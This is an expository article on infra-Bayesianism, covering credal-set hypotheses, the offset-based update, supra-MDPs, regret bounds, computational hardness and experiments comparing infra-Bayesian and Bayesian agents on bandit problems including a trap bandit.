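Most guarantees for pessimistic Bayesian agents assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesianism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning and decision-making, makes a weaker assumption. Each hypothesis describes only part of the environment's behaviour, and the agent plans for the worst case in whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified.

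### Environments too complex to describe

Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, set out the problem in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An agent can use only hypotheses that it has the resources to compute. The world is far more complex than that, since it contains the agent itself and possibly other agents that are more complex still, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it exactly. Brittany Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), calls this situation the most realistic setting.

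Realizability can fail even in a simple game. Suppose Alice and Bob play each other repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, so if Alice learns well, Bob's assumption about her may be false. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) write in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that finding a general and natural class that avoids this is still an open problem.

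Bayes' rule produces a posterior even when every hypothesis is false, and that posterior can put nearly all its probability on one of them. Suppose an agent believes that an action has a fixed success probability of either 0.2 or 0.7, and considers both equally likely. The true probability is 0.5. After 50 successes in 100 attempts, the agent favours 0.7 by about 800,000 to 1, and more data with the same success rate would increase those odds. If success earns a reward of 10, the agent values the action at about 7 and prefers it to a guaranteed 6, although the action's true expected reward is 5.

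### Hypotheses as credal sets

An agent that cannot learn everything about its environment may still learn some regularities. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0 and the remaining bits follow no pattern the agent can compute. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over sequences with zeros in those positions. The agent can use this hypothesis to predict half the bits without modelling the rest.

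For an agent that acts, a hypothesis assigns a credal set of distributions over histories to each policy. The *lower expectation* of a return $f$ over a credal set $\Psi$ is its lowest expected value,

$$\underline{\mathbb E}_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb E_\mu[f],$$

and the agent picks the policy with the highest lower expectation. For example, suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, with between 30 and 70 of each. A bet that pays 100 if a drawn ball is red has a lower expectation of 30, and so does the same bet on black. No single probability produces these two values, because the expected values of the two bets would add up to 100.

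The agent can also assign prior weights $w_i$ to several such hypotheses $\Psi_i$. It averages over the hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\underline{\mathbb E}_{\Psi_i}[f].$$

In the two-action example, suppose one hypothesis puts the unfamiliar action's success rate between 0.3 and 0.9, and another puts it between 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the unfamiliar action is worth $0.4\times3+0.6\times7=5.4$, which beats the familiar action's worst case of 5. A planner that took the worst case over both hypotheses would value the unfamiliar action at 3 and reject it.

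Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it, because at least one hypothesis must still contain the true environment. Broad hypotheses meet this condition easily but give weak guarantees. For example, the set of all possible environments contains the true one, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer any action.

### Why ordinary conditioning breaks plans

An agent with a credal set could respond to an observation by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and taking the worst case over the results. Diffractor and Vanessa use a small example to show that this can conflict with the agent's plan.

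Someone flips a fair coin. The agent sees the result, then announces "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

- **Copy:** the agent earns 1 if its announcement matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
- **Reverse heads:** if the coin shows tails, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it announces. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

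Before the flip, the best deterministic plan is to announce "tails" whatever the coin shows, which has an expected reward of 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse heads. Matching the coin would have an expected reward of 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse heads.

Suppose the coin shows heads. This was equally likely in both environments, so conditioning leaves both possible. Announcing "heads" earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse heads, while announcing "tails" earns 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse heads. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan to announce "tails". If "heads" earned 0.1 in Reverse heads instead of 0, the plan made before the flip would still be to announce "tails". But after conditioning, the worst case for "heads" would be 0.1, and the agent would switch to it.

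The conflict remains even if the agent can randomise. In the original example, the best randomised plan is to announce "tails" three times in four after heads and always after tails, which guarantees 0.625. After conditioning on heads, the agent would instead announce "tails" half the time.

The conflict arises because the same environment applies after heads and after tails. What the agent would have earned after tails affects which environment is worse overall, but conditioning discards this information. With a rectangular set, the worst-case environment could be chosen separately for each outcome. Both announcements after heads would then be equally good in the original plan too, so conditioning would be harmless.

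### Keeping the value of ruled-out branches

The infra-Bayesian update keeps the discarded information in a number called the *offset*. Each member of the set becomes a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ is its scale and $b$ is the offset. The pair gives a return $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b$. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

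$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \longmapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

Here $L$ is 1 for histories that agree with the observation and 0 for others, and $g$ is the return. The first part keeps the histories that are still possible, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The second part adds the expected return from the histories the observation rules out.

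In the coin example, the agent starts with $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$ in both environments and plans to announce "tails" if the coin shows tails. The tails branch had probability 0.5 and would have earned 1 in Copy and 0.5 in Reverse heads. After the coin shows heads, the weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 in both environments, and the offset $b$ is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse heads.

| Announcement after heads | Copy | Reverse heads | Worst case |
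|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent now prefers "tails", as it had planned. A final step shifts and rescales all values so that a return of 0 is worth 0 and a return of 1 is worth 1. This rescaling does not change the ranking. If each hypothesis is a single distribution and the agent averages over hypotheses, the offset is the same for every action and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

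The drawback is that beliefs are no longer separate from goals. The offset depends on the agent's goals and on what it would have done had things gone differently, neither of which a Bayesian agent needs in order to update.

### Supra-MDPs and robust MDPs

Gelb's introductory series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, applies these ideas to MDPs. A *supra-MDP* is an MDP in which each state-action pair has a credal set $\mathcal T(s,a)$ of distributions over the next state. "Supra" refers to the convention of measuring losses instead of rewards, so the worst case is the highest expected loss. If losses are negative rewards, planning in a supra-MDP is the same as solving a robust MDP with an sa-rectangular set, so robust value iteration finds a stationary optimal policy. The two approaches differ in how the agent uses the model.

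| | Robust MDP | Supra-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the set | Everything the agent's bounds leave possible | One hypothesis among several |
| Shape of the set | Any, though planning is easiest with rectangular sets | A credal set for each state and action |
| Nature's choice | Often one fixed kernel | A distribution at each step, which may depend on the whole history |
| Effect of more data | Confidence sets shrink towards the true kernel | The agent learns which hypotheses hold, but the sets stay the same size |
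| Usual aim | Find the policy with the highest worst-case value | Learn to achieve the worst-case value of the true hypothesis |

The row on data reflects different reasons for using a set. Confidence intervals shrink with more data because the kernel is fixed and the agent is uncertain only because it has limited samples. If an action's success rate depends on another person's mood, more observations may not narrow the range for the next attempt. A supra-MDP can describe this kind of range. It can also describe the ranges that arise when a planner merges states, which more data cannot narrow.

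Infra-Bayesianism lacks several tools that research on robust MDPs offers, including methods for building uncertainty sets from data with a known error probability, planning methods for some non-rectangular sets, and software that solves models with a million states. Infra-Bayesian theory usually takes the class of hypotheses as given and has few working implementations.

Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent weigh several uncertainty sets against each other and update them without abandoning its plans. It also covers hidden states and environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions, such as a game against someone who predicts its moves. Diffractor and Vanessa represent a predictor by a set with one environment for each policy the predictor might expect. In each environment, the agent receives the highest possible reward if it ever departs from the expected policy. The worst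 case is therefore always the environment in which the prediction is correct.

### What regret means here

The theory's main learning guarantees concern regret. Suppose the agent makes $T$ choices. It knows a class of hypotheses but not which of them is true. In each round it picks an action $x$, nature picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's credal set $h^*(x)$, and the agent observes an outcome $y$ drawn from that distribution and receives the reward $r(x,y)$. Nature may take everything that has happened so far into account. The regret is

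$$T\,V^*-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)\Big],\qquad V^*=\max_x\ \min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)].$$

The benchmark $V^*$ is the highest worst-case value under the true hypothesis, whereas minimax regret compares the agent with the best policy for the actual environment. In the original two-action example, with the bounds as the only hypothesis, $V^*$ is 5. An agent that always takes the familiar action has no regret relative to $V^*$, even if the unfamiliar action would have earned 9 every time.

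This benchmark is more demanding if the class also contains more specific hypotheses. If one of them correctly specifies the unfamiliar action's success rate as exactly 0.9, the agent has to learn to earn close to 9. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that low regret for every hypothesis means doing about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. They avoid comparing the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight because, in some robust MDPs, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with episode length.

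### Learning with linear hypotheses

A *bandit* is a decision problem without states, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions called arms. Kosoy (2024) studies bandits in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, where the agent's hypotheses are linear equations about the expected outcome. In one example, an agent sets a city's traffic lights each day. The expected number of leisure trips from a residential district is constant, but nobody can predict how those trips will divide between the beach and the cinema. The agent can learn the expected total and the expected traffic on a road that crosses both routes, and plan for the worst division of the leisure trips.

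Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, works in cycles:

1. Among the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, choose the one with the highest worst-case value.
2. Repeat the best action for that hypothesis until the average outcome can narrow the set of hypotheses substantially.
3. Discard the hypotheses that fit this average poorly, and start again.

The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what nature will do under that hypothesis. If the optimism is justified, the agent earns at least roughly the best worst-case value. If it isn't, the worse-than-expected outcomes rule out hypotheses, which can happen only a limited number of times.

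Ignoring logarithmic factors, IUCB's regret is at most of order

$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt T+D_Z^2\,C.$$

$D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of independent equations in each, $C$ is the range of the rewards, and $R$ measures the scale of the hypotheses. $S$ is the sine of an angle between a credal set and the edge of the space of possible outcomes. If this angle is small, a small error in the equations can move the worst outcome a long way, so the bound is weak. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, so there can be infinitely many. When there is a clear gap between hypotheses that favour different actions, regret grows only logarithmically with $T$.

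The restriction to equations matters because, as Kosoy found, hypotheses given as inequalities on the expected reward, such as "this action earns at least 0.7", often lead to poor regret bounds if the agent observes only the reward.

### A general bound, and one for robust MDPs

Appel and Kosoy's 2025 theory covers any class of credal-set hypotheses. Their algorithm estimates how the environment responds to each action, then chooses actions that either yield high reward or help distinguish the hypotheses. The estimates come from a simulated prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. A bettor gains wealth on average if its hypothesis is true and the market's prediction is far from that hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the predictions so that total wealth stays constant, which prevents any bettor from winning indefinitely. The predictions must therefore stay close to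 every true hypothesis most of the time.

Predictions that agree with a true hypothesis are not enough to ensure good choices. Suppose a true hypothesis allows any reward of at least 0.7 for an action, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction fits the hypothesis but is too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever rewards fall short of the predictions.

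For linear bandits with finitely many actions and outcomes, the theory gives a regret of order $D_Z\,R\,(1/S+1)\sqrt{D_W T}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. It grows with $D_Z$ instead of $D_Z^2$. For robust MDPs that restart after every $H$ steps, with $S$ now standing for the number of states and $A$ for the number of actions, the regret over $T$ episodes is of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

An earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Halving the average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes under the earlier bound and four times as many under the new one.

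The new bound applies when nature can hold the expected reward of an episode to at most 1, so average regret per episode cannot exceed 1 even without the bound. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the bound falls below this limit only after 25,000 episodes, even ignoring the factors that the notation omits.

### The cost of computation

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak give the first polynomial-time learner for a class of linear problems, in which the actions and outcomes form balls and the reward is linear. Their learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of action and expected outcome treated as possible, and enlarges the ellipsoid when an average outcome falls outside it.

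In the simpler version, the learner repeats each action $n$ times, so the noise in the average is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about $\log n$ blocks of $n$ rounds can cause an enlargement. These blocks add at most about $n\log n$ to the regret, and the rest add about $T/\sqrt n$. The best $n$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which makes the regret grow at the same rate.

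The improved version ends a block as soon as the evidence justifies an update, which reduces the regret to order $\sqrt T$. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the researchers' notes. No learner can do better by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of order $\sqrt T$.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Finding the action with the best worst case is then hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. In another example, learning is hard even though planning is easy. So a robust MDP can be easy to solve when its sa-rectangular set is known, but learning which set is right may still be hard.

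### An implementation and its tests

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. The agent stores only the corners of its set of pairs $(\lambda\mu,b)$, which is enough because the update is linear and cannot create new corners. As a check, the researchers gave it a single pair containing the same hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the two agents behaved identically in four bandit problems.

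One test uses two arms that give a reward of 1 or 0. The success probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and an unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It falls short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per step, when arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 is at 0.4. A Bayesian agent that is certain arm 1 is better can fall short by 0.5.

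Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick arm 2. The test shows that a badly chosen prior can greatly hurt a Bayesian agent's performance, but not that Bayesian agents generally do worse. A robust planner given the same intervals would also pick arm 2.

They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing 1. The agent took only the opaque box, which is the best choice if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time. But the agent had been given the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

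### The trap bandit

The most informative test has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, this is the only difference between the arms. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also sometimes yields −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better but none over whether the world is risky, so it plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents assign a fixed prior probability to the world being risky. One always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and another uses Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

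Regret in this test is the expected shortfall from the best policy for the actual world. The reported figures correspond to runs of 100 steps with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm, so each such pull adds 9.6 to the regret.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
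| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

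When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent matches a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and does far better than one with a very wrong prior. The agent with the very wrong prior has a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent. This is about what one would expect if it kept pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe occurred, since a 1 per cent risk per pull gives a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within 100 pulls.

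This happens only if the prior is very wrong. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm gives the higher reward, and assigns probability $\alpha$ to a risky world, it expects that arm to yield $0.7-10\alpha$ and the other to yield 0.3, so it avoids the trap whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.04. A Bayesian agent that considered safe and risky worlds equally likely would be as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

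When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution leads to higher regret. Its median regret is 39.6, which corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 of 100 steps, while the greedy Bayesian's median is 0.4. The greedy Bayesian would lose about 600 in the rare risky worlds, but its average regret is only about 7 even when those worlds are included.

### What the experiments leave open

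None of these tests involves a sequence of states, so they do not show whether the agent can plan over many steps, where robust MDPs are most useful. The comparison agents all have fixed priors, some deliberately wrong, and none is a robust planner or an agent that conditions without an offset. The results therefore support worst-case planning in general more than the methods specific to infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues list larger hypothesis classes, continuous states and multi-step decisions as future work.

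They also concede that their agent's regret grows linearly with time. In a safe world it loses 0.4 at every step, because it avoids the better arm and so never gathers evidence that the arm is safe. The $\sqrt T$ bounds still hold because they measure regret against a different benchmark, the worst-case value of a hypothesis. If "safe or risky" is a single hypothesis, that value is 0.3 per step, which the agent earns.

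Including "safe" as a separate hypothesis would raise the benchmark to 0.7 in safe worlds. The agent would have to test the suspect arm to reach it. Ruling out a 1 per cent risk per pull with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 pulls without a catastrophe, and in a risky world 300 pulls would have a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one.

### False hypotheses and irreversible mistakes

A catastrophe in the trap bandit carries a penalty of 1,000, but the agent has the same choices at the next step. The regret bounds likewise assume that every round or episode starts afresh. Without this assumption, low regret may be impossible. For example, if one of two doors leads to permanent ruin and nothing indicates which, every policy has high regret under at least one of the two hypotheses. Representing the hypotheses as credal sets does not change this.

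Infra-Bayesianism therefore addresses a different problem from Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, although both choose policies by their worst case. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers, and their agent relies on a mentor to avoid irreversible mistakes. Infra-Bayesian theory relaxes the assumption about the true environment, but its regret bounds do not protect against irreversible mistakes.

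The two approaches can lead to opposite actions. Suppose an agent has never pressed a particular button. IUCB would press it if doing so had the highest worst-case value under some hypothesis that fits the data, because even a bad result would be informative. Cohen and Hutter's agent would leave the button alone, or defer to its mentor, if any model in its top set predicted that pressing it would end all future reward.
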